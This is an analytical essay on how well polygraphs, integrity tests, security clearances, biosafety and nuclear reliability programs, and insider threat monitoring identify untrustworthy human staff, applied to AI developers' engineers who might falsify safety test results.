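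Vague screening questions are one reason people would be flagged wrongly. Someone knows whether she took a file home yesterday, but she may not know whether she has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorized person, and she may feel that she is lying when she is telling the truth. A question such as "Have you ever skipped a safety step?" would cause the same difficulty at an AI company, perhaps most of all for scrupulous engineers who remember every small omission. Screening applicants also requires inferring future conduct from past conduct of a different kind. The committee's example was whether past drug use predicts spying.

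The committee illustrated screening with a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, higher than it thought polygraph screening could achieve in practice. The index is the chance that a randomly chosen spy gets a more suspicious result than a randomly chosen loyal employee, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Setting of the test | Spies who fail | Loyal staff who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal staff who pass |
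|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive, to catch 80% of spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 8,392 |
| Strict, to limit false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 | 9,951 |

At the sensitive setting, about 200 loyal employees fail for every spy who does. The strict setting classifies over 99.5% of people correctly, but passing everybody without a test would be right 99.9% of the time. Stephen Fienberg, the statistician who chaired the committee, said in a 2002 statement presenting the findings that neither outcome was acceptable, and he called the polygraph a "blunt instrument".

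An integrity test with a validity of .15 is even less accurate. In the 1% row of the 5,000-person example, its accuracy index would be only about 0.61, and the developer would have to flag about 3,300 staff to catch 40 of the 50 who would cut a corner. A test as accurate as the committee's imaginary polygraph could catch the same number by flagging about 830.

The committee accepted that polygraph programs might deter violations and prompt confessions. But this works only while people believe the polygraph is accurate, and managers who believe that may relax their other precautions. AI researchers would probably be hard to convince, because many of them evaluate classifiers for a living and could work out the error rates themselves.

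### What has happened since 2003

In October 2006 the Energy Department began requiring a specific cause for polygraph screening. By its own count, this cut the number of people covered from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department still tested people at random but would not deny anyone access based on a test result alone.

Researchers still disagree about the test's accuracy. Iacono and Ben-Shakhar's *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019) reviewed the later studies and found that their quality had changed little and that the 2003 conclusions still stood. Honts, Thurber and Handler's *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test* (2021) was much more favorable. It combined 138 datasets and found a correlation of .69 between the test's verdict and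 whether the person was lying. The correlation was somewhat higher in the field (.76) than in experiments (.64), contrary to critics who had dismissed laboratory results as too favorable.

The field figure should be treated with caution because most of those studies relied on confessions to establish who had lied. An examiner who believes a suspect failed will press for a confession, and if the suspect confesses, the case is counted as a correct result. A liar who passes goes home and usually never enters the data. Honts and colleagues acknowledge that the field studies' uniform methods are a weakness, though two studies that established guilt in another way got similar results.

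The dispute matters less for screening than it seems. Honts and colleagues excluded broad pre-employment tests. Their correlation converts to an accuracy index of 0.91, and the 2003 table already assumes 0.90. So even if their favorable estimate is right and carries over to screening, the 1,598 loyal employees still fail. In a typical group of the studies, a "deceptive" verdict added the most information when about a third of the people tested were guilty, as when investigators have three suspects and one culprit. That is a much higher share than in a workforce with one offender in a hundred, or in a thousand.

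Organizations still screen people. *Building a second-opinion tool for classical polygraph* describes banks that test job candidates, and regularly retest staff in sensitive roles, on subjects such as bribery, gambling and insider trading. The researchers proposed detecting examiners' errors by having another examiner review the session. Critics answered in *The unassailable nature of ground truth in scientific research* that a disagreement between two examiners is only a difference of opinion, since neither knows who lied. An AI company would have the same problem if it judged its screening by whether a second manager agreed with the first.

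Polygraphs also remain popular for hunting leakers. *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (Loving, 2026) relays a New York Times report that investigators tested officers and civilians in August 2026 over leaks to journalists. This is more like investigating an incident than screening a whole workforce, so the base rate of leakers may be higher. In *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*, O'Neill (2026), who spent 27 years at the CIA, was still wary of how certain the results can appear.

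### Does a high rate of false positives rule a test out?

Critics have made the same complaint about integrity tests. *"Integrity Testing" for Personnel Selection: An Unsparing Perspective* (1993) argues that, even on charitable assumptions, the tests would label too many honest applicants as potential thieves. Martin and Terris, in *Reemphasizing Martin and Terris's (1991a) "Predicting Infrequent Behavior"*, reply that this objection has merit in some situations but is generally misplaced in personnel selection.

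The case for screening is stronger where a company has far more applicants than jobs. Suppose that 5,000 people apply for 500 posts and that 10% of them would cut corners. The company has to turn away 4,500 people whatever it does. If it hires by lottery, it takes on about 50 corner-cutters and rejects 4,050 people who would have behaved well. If it hires the 500 with the best scores on a test of validity .15, it takes on about 30 corner-cutters and rejects 4,030 people who would have behaved well. Most of the rejections are still "wrong", but the test reduces both kinds of error. Its errors should be compared with those the company would make without it, because even a perfect test would reject 4,000 people who would have behaved well.

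Frontier developers probably have enough applicants for this to apply to some junior and administrative jobs. But they also hire for ability, which has almost no correlation with integrity scores. Suppose the company would otherwise hire the ablest 500 of the 5,000 applicants. If it first rejects the half with the worst integrity scores, it has to hire the ablest fifth of the remainder instead of the ablest tenth of everyone. The number of corner-cutters among the 500 then falls from 50 to about 40. Some companies might accept less able hires, on average, in exchange for that reduction.

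For senior technical posts, the argument mostly fails. If only 20 people in the world have the experience a team needs and three of them are willing to move, the company can't easily replace a rejected candidate with an equally good one. Suppose one of the three gets a score that would put her in the worst tenth. At a base rate of 10%, there is an 85% chance that she would never cut a corner, compared with 90% for an unscreened candidate. Few hiring managers would give up a rare specialist over those five percentage points. If they did, a rival might hire her the same month, and any risk she posed would move to that developer.

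### When one bad decision could be catastrophic

The reply is stronger if one shortcut could do enormous damage. Let *p* be the chance that a flagged person would cut a corner, *H* the harm from that shortcut, and *C* the loss from dismissing someone who wouldn't have cut one. Dismissing flagged people makes sense if *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. In the 1% row, 491 flags are wrong and about nine are right, so *H* has to be at least 53 times *C*. If a falsified test could lead to the release of a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, the harm could easily exceed that.

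But the same reasoning also applies to the people who passed. Of the 4,500 unflagged staff, 41 (0.9%) would cut a corner, so once *H* is more than about 110 times *C*, the formula favors dismissing them as well. The test therefore changes the decision only when *H* is between roughly 53 and 110 times *C*. Above that range, the company is letting too much depend on one person's honesty.

Dismissals would also do little to reduce the danger. Suppose each of the 50 corner-cutters has a 2% chance of causing a disaster over some period. The chance that at least one does is 64%. If the company dismisses all 500 flagged staff and replaces them with unscreened people, it removes nine corner-cutters and brings in about five new ones, and the chance of a disaster falls to about 60%. If software recorded test results directly, none of the 50 could take the shortcut of entering a pass by hand.

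The argument is stronger for a few critical posts. If a company is choosing ten people who may approve a release and has 40 suitable employees, passing over someone with a bad score does little harm, because she keeps her job and the company has others to choose from. *C* is therefore small, and even weak evidence can decide the choice. The Energy Department took a step toward this approach when it cut its polygraph program to about a tenth of its former size. The approach still assumes that the score is somewhat related to safety shortcuts, which nobody has demonstrated.

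### If a flag only leads to a second look

A company could also keep everyone it flags and look at them more closely. *Pre-Employment Polygraph Screening* (2009), published in the polygraph examiners' own journal, similarly argues that no screening test is perfect and that people who use the results should understand false positives and base rates. The National Research Council advised that, if agencies used the polygraph at all, a failed test should trigger only a detailed investigation and never justify action by itself.

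Doctors use imperfect screening tests because they can check the positives with a more accurate test, which is usually more expensive or invasive. The committee found no such follow-up test for the polygraph. It saw good theoretical reasons to use several methods in sequence but found no serious research on doing so.

Even a good follow-up investigation would leave many mistakes. If it were right about 90% of guilty people and 90% of innocent people, it would confirm about eight of the nine real cases among the 500 staff flagged in the 1% row. It would also wrongly find about 49 of the other 491 guilty, so about six in seven of the people found guilty would be innocent.

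AI developers have an advantage over spy-catchers, at least with current employees, because an auditor can check recorded test results against the computer logs. That could be far more accurate than an interview about an engineer's character. At a base rate of 10%, auditing the 500 flagged staff would cover 76 corner-cutters, compared with 50 for a random 500. That is a real gain if the logs reveal the kind of shortcuts they take, and the audits would do little harm to innocent people if they are routine and discreet. But once a company has automated the comparison, it can probably check everyone, and then it doesn't need the screening test. Applicants have no logs at the company yet, so the follow-up would have to rely on interviews and references.

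A flag can harm innocent people even if it only leads to further investigation. Honts and colleagues describe court testimony from 2016 that the FBI designed its polygraph tests to avoid missing liars, with almost no concern for false positives, and treated inconclusive results as signs of deception. Honts had earlier calculated that, under this policy, 83% of innocent people tested would face interrogation and the risk of a false confession. Suspicion can also drive people out before anyone has established wrongdoing. The National Research Council warned that security organizations could lose highly skilled staff through false positives and the fear of them, and skilled researchers at an AI company could usually find another job within weeks.

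## Do security clearances identify untrustworthy people?

A security clearance is a government's decision that someone may see its secrets. Integrity tests and polygraphs reduce a person to a single result, but officials base a clearance on years of the person's life and keep checking after they grant it. In October 2015, more than 4.2 million people were eligible for access to classified information in the United States, according to the *2015 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the country's intelligence agencies.

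### From questionnaire to continuous vetting

An applicant for a security clearance fills in a long questionnaire, Standard Form 86, about her past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and dealings with the police. Lying on it can be a crime. Investigators compare her answers with credit, court and employment records, and for higher clearances they also interview her and people who know her. In fiscal 2015, one in ten top secret cases took more than 311 days at the CIA and more than 395 at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which runs most federal background checks, is trying to speed them up with AI that makes small decisions and passes the results to a human (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*).

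Adjudicators then decide whether the applicant may hold a clearance. Throughout the federal government, they use the 13 guidelines in the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines*, which took effect in 2017 and are usually known as Directive 4. Each guideline lists facts that could disqualify an applicant and facts that could ease the concern. For example, unpaid debts count against her, but less so if she fell behind after losing her job and is now repaying them.

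The guidelines contain no points or weights. The adjudicator makes an "overall common sense judgment" of the whole person, considering how serious, frequent and recent the conduct was, its circumstances, and the person's age and motive at the time. The adjudicator also considers whether the person acted voluntarily, has changed, could be pressured over the matter, or is likely to do it again. Any remaining doubt counts against the person. Under the directive as written, adjudicators should therefore risk rejecting trustworthy people rather than clear someone dangerous.

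Applicants who are denied a clearance can ask for a review. According to *Security Clearance Denial Rates*, an article by Jones on a job board for people with clearances, employees of defense contractors receive a written statement of reasons and have 20 days to answer it. Contested cases can go to a hearing. An agency can also grant a clearance on conditions, such as extra monitoring or regular financial statements.

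Agencies used to reinvestigate clearance holders every five or ten years. They have been replacing this with continuous vetting, in which computers regularly check criminal, financial and other records and alert officials to anything new. The alerts are useful only if officials act on them. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that contractors have asked for more data on the system, and that the agency running it is gathering information on how officials resolve alerts. An inspector general found that dozens of federal immigration employees had stayed in sensitive posts despite security concerns (Newhouse, 2026, *Dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns*). The Department of Homeland Security disputes that the employees held national security positions for years without proper vetting.

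### Which guidelines concern safety

Most of the 13 security clearance guidelines address disloyalty, vulnerability to pressure or impaired judgment. Only a few concern conduct like cutting safety corners.

| Guidelines | Main concern | Bearing on safety shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference, outside activities | Divided loyalty and conflicts of interest | Relevant to sabotage for a foreign power, but not to loyal staff |
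| Sexual behavior | Crime, poor judgment and blackmail | Very little |
| Financial considerations | Debt as a motive for crime, and poor self-control | Weak |
| Alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions | Impaired judgment and reliability | Mostly relevant to errors |
| Criminal conduct | Unwillingness to obey laws | Some, if the person disregards rules in general |
| Personal conduct | Dishonesty and rule-breaking | Direct |
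| Handling protected information | Breaking the rules that protect secrets | Some, as evidence of how a person treats rules |
| Use of information technology | Misusing systems or data | Some, if the shortcut involves altering records |

The personal conduct guideline is the closest match. It covers deliberately giving false information to an employer, a pattern of dishonesty or rule violations, and breaking a written commitment that was a condition of employment. But it mainly concerns honesty during the clearance process. Applicants who refuse to answer investigators' questions truthfully will normally fail. The directive states that deliberate falsification "may be predictive" of whether someone will protect national security, which is a plausible assumption but not a measured relationship.

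The guideline on protected information also covers companies' proprietary information, so it could apply to an engineer who keeps a model's design on her personal laptop. She might ignore testing rules too, or she might test carefully but find the storage rules pointless, and the guideline does not distinguish between these cases.

Adjudicators have no discretion over some misconduct. The directive forbids agencies to clear anyone who currently uses illegal drugs, and allows no waivers. An adjudicator would weigh the motives and circumstances of an engineer who falsified a safety record years ago, but would have to reject a scrupulous colleague who uses illegal drugs on weekends.

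### How often agencies refuse

In fiscal 2015, denial rates for initial applications ranged from 0.0% at the Defense Intelligence Agency to 8.5% at the CIA. ODNI attributes the differences to procedure, since the FBI and the State Department, for instance, may drop unsuitable applicants earlier and not count them as denials. The CIA's higher rate therefore does not show that it is stricter.

Later figures are scarce. Jones reports that the Defense Department's main adjudication office closed 836,461 cases in fiscal 2021 and recorded 1,810 denials and revocations, or 0.22%. The total mixes clearances with other kinds of vetting, so the rate for clearance applicants alone may be quite different. The Government Accountability Office (2025), which audits the government for Congress, also found more than 60% of the clearance data it reviewed unreliable. Jones describes one case in which the National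 Geospatial-Intelligence Agency reported 839 top secret decisions on contractors for one quarter, though its own case records showed 142.

Low denial rates are surprising because adjudicators are supposed to count every doubt against the applicant. Employers may weed out weak candidates first, and people with something to hide may never apply. Adjudicators may also apply the rule leniently. The published rates are consistent with all three explanations.

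Full investigations turn up things that applicants conceal. Jones describes a 2017 letter from the Defense Department about 486 contractor staff who were eventually denied clearances. Of these, 165 had been working on interim clearances, and 151 of those had undisclosed problems that the initial checks had missed. This is decent evidence that an investigation finds information that a questionnaire doesn't, but it does not show that those 151 people would have betrayed anyone's trust at work.

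Financial considerations were by far the most common problem, appearing in 378 of the 486 denials. Personal conduct appeared in 102, and some cases cited several guidelines. If the same pattern held at a frontier AI developer, where most engineers are well paid, the financial guideline would seldom apply, and personal conduct, the guideline closest to safety conduct, would matter in perhaps a fifth of denials. Psychological problems were the sole reason for only 12 denials or revocations in about 2.4 million adjudicative actions between 2012 and 2018.

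### Spies who passed

Defense Department researchers have kept a database of American spies for decades. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) describes 209 people who committed espionage or related offenses. Of these, 138 held a clearance when they began, 62 did not, and the status of nine is unknown. Twelve of the 62 used secrets they remembered or had kept from earlier access. So about three quarters of those whose status is known had official access to secrets at some point.

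The fact that some people with clearances became spies is weaker evidence against clearances than it looks. Spies need secrets, and governments mostly give secrets to people with clearances, so most spies would have one however good the screening was. Such cases are also very rare. Only 37 of the known offenders with clearances began offending in 1990 or later. Compared with the 4.2 million people eligible for access to classified information in 2015, that is fewer than one in 100,000 over 25 years, though others have presumably escaped detection. At a base rate that low, even a very good test would, like the polygraph, flag many more innocent people than spies.

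The database also shows why a check at the start of a career can fail. More than half of the offenders who began since 1990 were at least 40. Harold Nicholson had been a CIA officer since the 1980s when he began selling secrets to Russia in 1994, and he blamed a bitter and costly divorce. Benjamin Bishop, a retired Army officer who worked for a contractor in Hawaii, was 59 when he met a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student at a conference. They began an affair, and he gave her classified information. His clearance relied on him to report his own foreign contacts, and he changed her name on the forms to a man's.

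Such events are easier to recognize as warnings afterward. Of the offenders who started since 1990, 15% were separated or divorced when they started, up from 6% in the earliest group, but Herbig notes that divorce was also becoming more common among Americans. A government that treated every divorce as a warning sign would investigate a great many loyal people.

Other spies had decided to spy before they received clearances. Kendall Myers started working for Cuba in the late 1970s, and his Cuban recruiter told him to look for a job with access to secrets. He later obtained a top secret clearance at the State Department and spied there for about two decades. Because he was already an agent when he was investigated, identifying him did not require predicting what he would do.

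Money was a motive for 45% of spies who began in the 1980s but for 28% of those who began later, and about two thirds of the later group received no payment. A search for debts and unexplained wealth would find nothing unusual about many of them.

The Aldrich Ames case illustrates other weaknesses in the system. Ames had worked at the CIA for more than two decades when he got into debt during a divorce and began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. He later paid $540,000 in cash for a house while on a government salary. The purchase gave the agency grounds under the rules to investigate him, but the FBI did not arrest him until 1994.

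Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 to 2001. The bureau trusted its agents so much that it never gave him a polygraph test or required him to make regular financial disclosures. By the end, his clearance was very weak evidence that he could be trusted, because nobody had seriously tested it in years.

Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency, gave journalists many secret documents in 2013 because he believed the agency's surveillance was wrong. Most of the clearance guidelines concern foreign ties, personal problems or past misconduct, and an employee can come to object to their employer's work without any of these.

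Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified documents in an online chat group. Months before his arrest in 2023, supervisors had caught him taking notes on intelligence he did not need for his work and told him to stop. Some of them did not tell security officials everything they knew, even though seeing him break the rules had given them better evidence than any background check could have provided.

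Safety shortcuts most resemble the Ames and Teixeira cases. Launch pressure may arise long after hiring, as Ames's debts did, and colleagues may notice a shortcut well before an investigator does, as they did with Teixeira's note-taking. But the database covers people who leaked or stole information, often for a foreign government, and includes nobody whose offense was falsifying a safety test to help an employer. Its findings on motive therefore can't be applied to an engineer who does this.

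### Why nobody can calculate the accuracy

Measuring the accuracy of clearances requires knowing what refused applicants would have done with access to secrets. An agency cannot learn this from its own records, because it never gave them access. Suppose it screens 10,000 people, clears 9,500 and refuses 500, and ten of those it cleared commit a serious breach of trust over the next ten years. If the refused applicants would have offended at the same rate, refusing them prevented only about half a case on average. If one in ten of them would have offended, it prevented 50 cases.

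Following refused applicants into other jobs would not help much in checking whether the refusals were right. Someone who ends up at a bank has no access to missile designs, so her good behavior there doesn't show whether she would have sold them. A government could test its judgments by clearing some applicants at random, but none is likely to do so with real secrets.

Partial tests are possible. Directive 4 allows agencies to grant clearances despite unresolved problems and requires them to record these exceptions. A researcher could check whether people with exceptions later commit more security violations, which are much more common than espionage. The comparison would be imperfect because agencies choose the most promising cases for exceptions and may watch those people more closely. A researcher could also study people who worked with secrets on interim clearances before the government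 decided they were unsuitable, and compare their conduct in that period with that of other new staff.

Agreement between adjudicators is easier to measure than accuracy. Several adjudicators could judge the same files without knowing each other's decisions. Reasonable people could easily disagree about the same debt or old lie, because the 13 guidelines and nine factors have no weights. Comparing the CIA's denial rate with the State Department's doesn't show how often adjudicators disagree, because the agencies judge different applicants and count denials differently. Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove accuracy, since every adjudicator might reject applicants with large debts when debt is a poor predictor of betrayal.

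### Laboratories with dangerous pathogens

Biologists faced a similar problem after someone mailed anthrax spores to several Americans in 2001, killing five people. The FBI eventually suspected Bruce Ivins, a scientist with approved access. Congress required background checks for anyone working with "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that the government considers most dangerous. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, described how the checks worked at the time in its 2009 report, *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents*.

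A researcher gave her fingerprints and answered questions about things such as crimes and drug use. Officials then searched federal databases to see whether she belonged to a prohibited category, which included people convicted of serious crimes, users of illegal drugs, people a court had committed to a mental institution, and suspected terrorists. She needed a new assessment every five years, and between assessments the FBI learned automatically if police arrested her. This procedure was much narrower than a clearance because it looked for specific facts instead of judging her character.

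Fewer than 1% of applicants were in a prohibited category. The board took this as a sign that laboratories were already doing a good job of screening people before they applied. That may be right, but the figure would be just as low if laboratories did no screening and few scientists had criminal records. It also doesn't count untrustworthy people who belong to none of the categories.

The government had asked the board whether to require a national personnel reliability program, with measures such as psychological tests, credit checks, polygraphs and clearances. The board listed the characteristics of a reliable researcher, including emotional stability, a clean record of professional conduct, freedom from vulnerability to coercion, and a positive attitude toward safety measures and standard procedures. An AI developer might draw up much the same list. The board found some of these characteristics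 "exceedingly difficult to measure in any objective way" and was unsure whether they predicted who would become a threat.

It similarly found that psychological tests could often detect major mental illness, but that identifying someone with malicious intent was extremely difficult, if not impossible. Clearance investigations looked for weaknesses such as debt or an affair, which many people have without ever giving in to blackmail. Credit checks were "essentially meaningless" as a measure of vulnerability, partly because the staff ranged from graduate students to tenured professors, whose finances differ. Nobody had objective criteria for judging reliability from the information these tools did produce.

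The board found little evidence that the extra measures could identify insiders who might steal or deliberately misuse a pathogen, though this did not prove that the measures fail. It advised against a mandatory national program, and it also feared that talented researchers would move to fields with fewer intrusive checks. A reliability program might conceivably be better at finding people who skip procedures, because ordinary rule-breaking is more common and easier to observe than terrorism, but nobody had shown this.

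The board preferred engaged leadership, close teams and a culture in which colleagues report worrying behavior. Its support for these measures was expert opinion: many of the people it consulted considered them the best defense. The board did not hold that opinion to the standard of proof that psychological tests and credit checks had failed to meet.

The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) noted that the people accused in several major American espionage and terrorism cases had passed their screening, so it also considered how to monitor staff afterward. Under US rules adopted in 2012, laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents, such as the Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium, must assess people's suitability before granting them access and continue to assess it afterward. They must also have procedures for staff to report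 concerns about themselves and their colleagues. Each laboratory can design its own assessment, so passing at one may not mean the same as passing at another.

### The nuclear reliability program

The reliability programs that the board considered were modeled on those for nuclear and chemical weapons. The US military's nuclear Personnel Reliability Program dates from the 1960s and covers people who guard, maintain or could launch nuclear weapons. It requires a background investigation and a review of the person's health records by medical staff. A certifying official, often her commander, also examines her work record, interviews her and decides whether she is fit for that particular duty.

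She keeps her certification only as long as she stays fit. She has to report problems that could affect her work, such as a new medication or a family crisis, and her colleagues and supervisors have to report signs of trouble too. The official can take her off nuclear duty for a few days without accusing her of anything, or remove her permanently if the problem is serious. According to NSABB, such programs usually include annual physical examinations, random drug tests and repeated psychological evaluations.

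The military supplements certification with a two-person rule. Nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon, and each person present must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. If an AI developer applied this rule to the launch example, a second engineer would have to look at the test before anyone could record a pass, and she could do so without knowing anything about her colleague's debts or character.

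In one respect, the program suits safety work better than a clearance does, because it considers whether someone is fit for a specific task now. An evaluator who has slept four hours a night all week could tell her manager, and somebody else could approve the results until she recovered. This depends on her being able to speak up without damaging her career, which may be difficult two days before a launch.

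NSABB's working group studied the nuclear and chemical programs and found little evidence that such screening predicts misconduct. Air Force missile officers certified under the program still cheated by sharing answers to their proficiency tests. The program mainly looks for instability, illness and disloyalty, so it can miss a healthy, loyal officer who cheats.

### If the engineer applied for a clearance

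If the engineer in the launch example had needed a clearance to test models for dangerous capabilities, she would almost certainly have received one. She paid her bills, had never been in trouble with the police and would have answered every question truthfully. Clearing her would have been the right decision on the evidence available, because she had not yet falsified anything. A colleague with heavy debts and close relatives abroad would have faced a harder investigation and might well have failed, even if he would never record a result before the test had finished.

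Now suppose she has recorded the false pass, and an investigator learns of it when her clearance comes up for review. Knowingly giving her employer false information falls under the personal conduct guideline. If she had signed a commitment to follow the testing procedures as a condition of her job, breaking it would be a separate concern. If this was her first false entry, there is no pattern of dishonesty. The guideline on protected information probably would not apply, because she has not disclosed or mishandled any secrets.

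The guideline on information technology might apply, since it covers unauthorized manipulation of data. But one of its mitigating conditions is that the misuse was "minor and done solely in the interest of organizational efficiency and effectiveness", and she could argue that this describes what she did. An adjudicator could reply that a false result on a dangerous-capability test is not minor, and that the condition does not excuse dishonesty under the personal conduct guideline. But motive is one of the nine general factors, so her wish to help the company could count in her favor under that guideline too. It would also help if she had corrected the entry before anyone confronted her.

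All of this assumes that the investigator learns about the false test result. Continuous vetting would not detect it, because it does not show up in arrest records or credit reports. The employee's colleagues might tell him if they noticed it and considered it misconduct. He could also find it in the computer logs, but he would have no particular reason to ask for them.

A clearance would be more useful against an employee paid by a foreign government to enter the same false pass. Investigators look for secret foreign contacts and unexplained money, although they can miss a committed agent, as they did with Kendall Myers. A clearance would probably do nothing about a launch head who openly waives the test. If he has the authority to waive it and records his decision truthfully, he has not lied, leaked anything or broken a rule, and none of the 13 guidelines clearly applies to him.

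## Do insider threat programs catch trouble early?

Insider threat programs monitor what employees do on the job to find staff who may misuse their access, while hiring tests and clearance investigations mostly judge people by their past. This makes sense because most known insiders became a threat only after they joined, as Martin and Mercer note in *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025). In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, gave WikiLeaks a huge number of secret documents. The next year President Obama ordered US agencies with classified computer networks to set up insider threat programs.

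### What the programs watch

An insider threat program combines information usually held by separate departments. Computer logs show who copied which files and when. Managers and colleagues report behavior that worries them. Personnel staff know about bad reviews, disputes and resignations, and some employers also learn of arrests or debts.

Suppose an engineer copies 300 files to a personal account late one evening. She may be working from home to meet a deadline. But if she resigned that morning, and a colleague has heard she is joining a competitor, an analyst has good reason to ask her about the files.

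*United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), the US Department of Justice's indictment of a Google engineer, describes how Google collected records of when and where staff badged into buildings, the internet addresses they logged in from, and their file transfers. Software and human analysts searched the combined data for signs of trouble. If an employee's badge opened a door in one place while their account logged in from another, the system alerted a security team. After an alert like this, someone has to find out what happened and decide whether to drop the matter, offer help, restrict the person's access or investigate further.

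### The critical path

Analysts also need some idea of which combinations of signs matter, and the critical-path model is a widely used guide. *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (Shaw and Sellers, 2015), published in a CIA journal, sets out the model, using past cases to describe four steps that tend to come before a hostile act, roughly in this order.

The path begins with a predisposition the employee brings to the job. It may be a psychiatric disorder or drinking problem that affects judgment, trouble getting along with others, a history of breaking rules, or ties to people with competing interests. John Walker, who later sold US Navy secrets to the Soviet Union, had been in trouble for burgling a gas station in 1955. Few people with such histories ever harm their employers.

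Stress comes next and can be personal, professional or financial. Thomas Dolce, a civilian Army employee convicted of espionage, said he did most of his spying during the three years his wife was dying of cancer. Happy events also count as stress if they force a person to adjust to new responsibilities.

The strain then shows in concerning behavior that others can see, such as repeated lateness, arguments, unreported foreign travel or security violations. Before the WikiLeaks disclosures, Manning posted a YouTube video showing the inside of a secure facility.

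The last step is a poor response by the organization. Managers may ignore the behavior, investigate it badly, or overreact. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer who lost his job for spying on executives' messages and hacked the company several years later. He said he did it because security staff had humiliated him. Shaw and Sellers also cite research in which dismissed employees carried out more than 80% of the sabotage of computer systems in critical infrastructure. A company that fires everyone its program flags could therefore provoke some of the attacks it is trying to prevent.

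An employee can leave the path at any point, for instance if a manager notices the strain and helps. Shaw and Sellers suggest that investigators could score each factor and use the total to decide whom to look at first.

### Was Bruce Ivins on the path?

The anthrax letters sent to targets in the media and Congress in 2001 infected 22 people, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Amerithrax Case*. The Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, had acted alone. It closed the case in February 2010, according to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011). Ivins had killed himself in 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

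A federal judge authorized a panel of mostly psychiatrists to study Ivins's mental health records and draw lessons for preventing future attacks. Its March 2011 report concluded that the anthrax attacks could have been anticipated and prevented (KUNC's *Army Could Have Prevented Anthrax Attacks* (2011)).

The panel's findings fit the critical path closely. Ivins had a long history of mental illness and an obsession with a college sorority. The stress came from questions about his work on an anthrax vaccine, and the panel believed he wanted revenge and professional vindication. He did not disclose his illness on medical forms, and officials did not follow up on his troubling behavior, according to The Washington Times (2011). Good Morning America's *2001 Anthrax Attacks Preventable* quotes the panel's conclusion that the disqualifying information was "readily available in the medical record"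 to personnel if they had pursued it.

This case calls for caution because Ivins may not have been guilty. A separate scientific committee found the laboratory evidence consistent with the FBI's conclusion "but not as definitive as stated", as the Associated Press (2011) reported. The FBI replied that it had also relied on a traditional investigation. The behavioral panel found the FBI's case persuasive, but its chairman, the psychiatrist Gregory Saathoff, had consulted on the investigation, which the blog emptywheel criticized in *New Standard for Justice* (2011). If Ivins was innocent, his case is a false positive, in which a troubled man's records seemed to lead toward a mass murder he didn't commit.

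The other reason is hindsight, which is a problem even if Ivins was guilty. One of the supposed warnings was that he had put question marks beside some questions on a form in 1987, 14 years before the attacks. Nobody knows how many other laboratory scientists had filled in a form oddly or hidden a psychiatric diagnosis. The panel offered no way to tell Ivins apart from them, and none of its members believed a bioterrorist profile exists, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012).

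The Army was slow to react. It granted Ivins a security clearance in September 2004, three years after the attacks, CBS News reported. It withdrew his access to the strain used in them in November 2007, after the FBI raided his house. He lost access to all the laboratories in March 2008, after he failed to report a laboratory accident immediately. That lapse is the closest thing in the case to cutting a safety corner, but it came more than six years after the attacks, so it could not have served as a warning of them.

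### How many harmless employees show the same signs?

Shaw and Sellers support their model with figures from earlier research on offenders.

| Sign | How often it appeared | Cases studied |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulties with alcohol | 20 of 24 | Convicted American spies |
| Significant earlier violations, such as fraud or violence | 30% | People who attacked computer systems in critical infrastructure |
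| A bad experience at work before passing on secrets | 92% | People who gave secrets to foreign governments |
| Behavior that had already come to the employer's attention | 80% | Insiders who misused their organization's computer systems |
| Noticeable planning | 37% | Insider attacks in the financial sector |

These figures do not show how many harmless staff have the same signs. The 92% figure counts a poor performance review, a stressful workplace or a conflict with a colleague as a bad experience. Most people who have worked for a few years have had at least one of these, so the figure might be nearly as high for loyal employees.

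An insider threat program's usefulness depends on how many innocent staff show the same warning signs as offenders, which studies of offenders don't measure. Suppose a frontier AI developer has 5,000 staff, five of whom will steal or sabotage something, and four of those five first draw attention by being late, arguing or breaking a security rule. If 20% of the other staff do the same, the program has to examine about 1,000 people to find the four. If only 1% do, it has to examine 54.

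Shaw and Sellers say that risk grows as the factors accumulate, and that very few employees show all of them. This is plausible, but if even 1% of this company's staff did, that would be 50 people, ten times the number of offenders. Shaw and Sellers also acknowledge that the science of judging security risks "remains in its infancy" and that its ability to predict who will do harm is not well established.

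Studying only known offenders also creates bias, because people who get caught may be more reckless or visibly troubled than those who don't. And researchers who already know that someone is a spy can find warning signs in almost any life. Shaw and Sellers cite Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba while working at the Defense Intelligence Agency, as an example of concerning behavior because she reportedly left an urgent meeting during a crisis and alienated her colleagues. In later work, the model's developers cite her as a spy who kept a low profile and whom the model could miss.

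The developers have since run a small pilot study with a comparison group, using a points scale based on the model. People regarded as trustworthy averaged 14.8, people referred for investigation 27.0, and known offenders 51.7. The order is encouraging, but the offenders may have scored higher partly because investigators had examined their lives much more thoroughly. The developers describe the results as preliminary, and they also sell training in the method.

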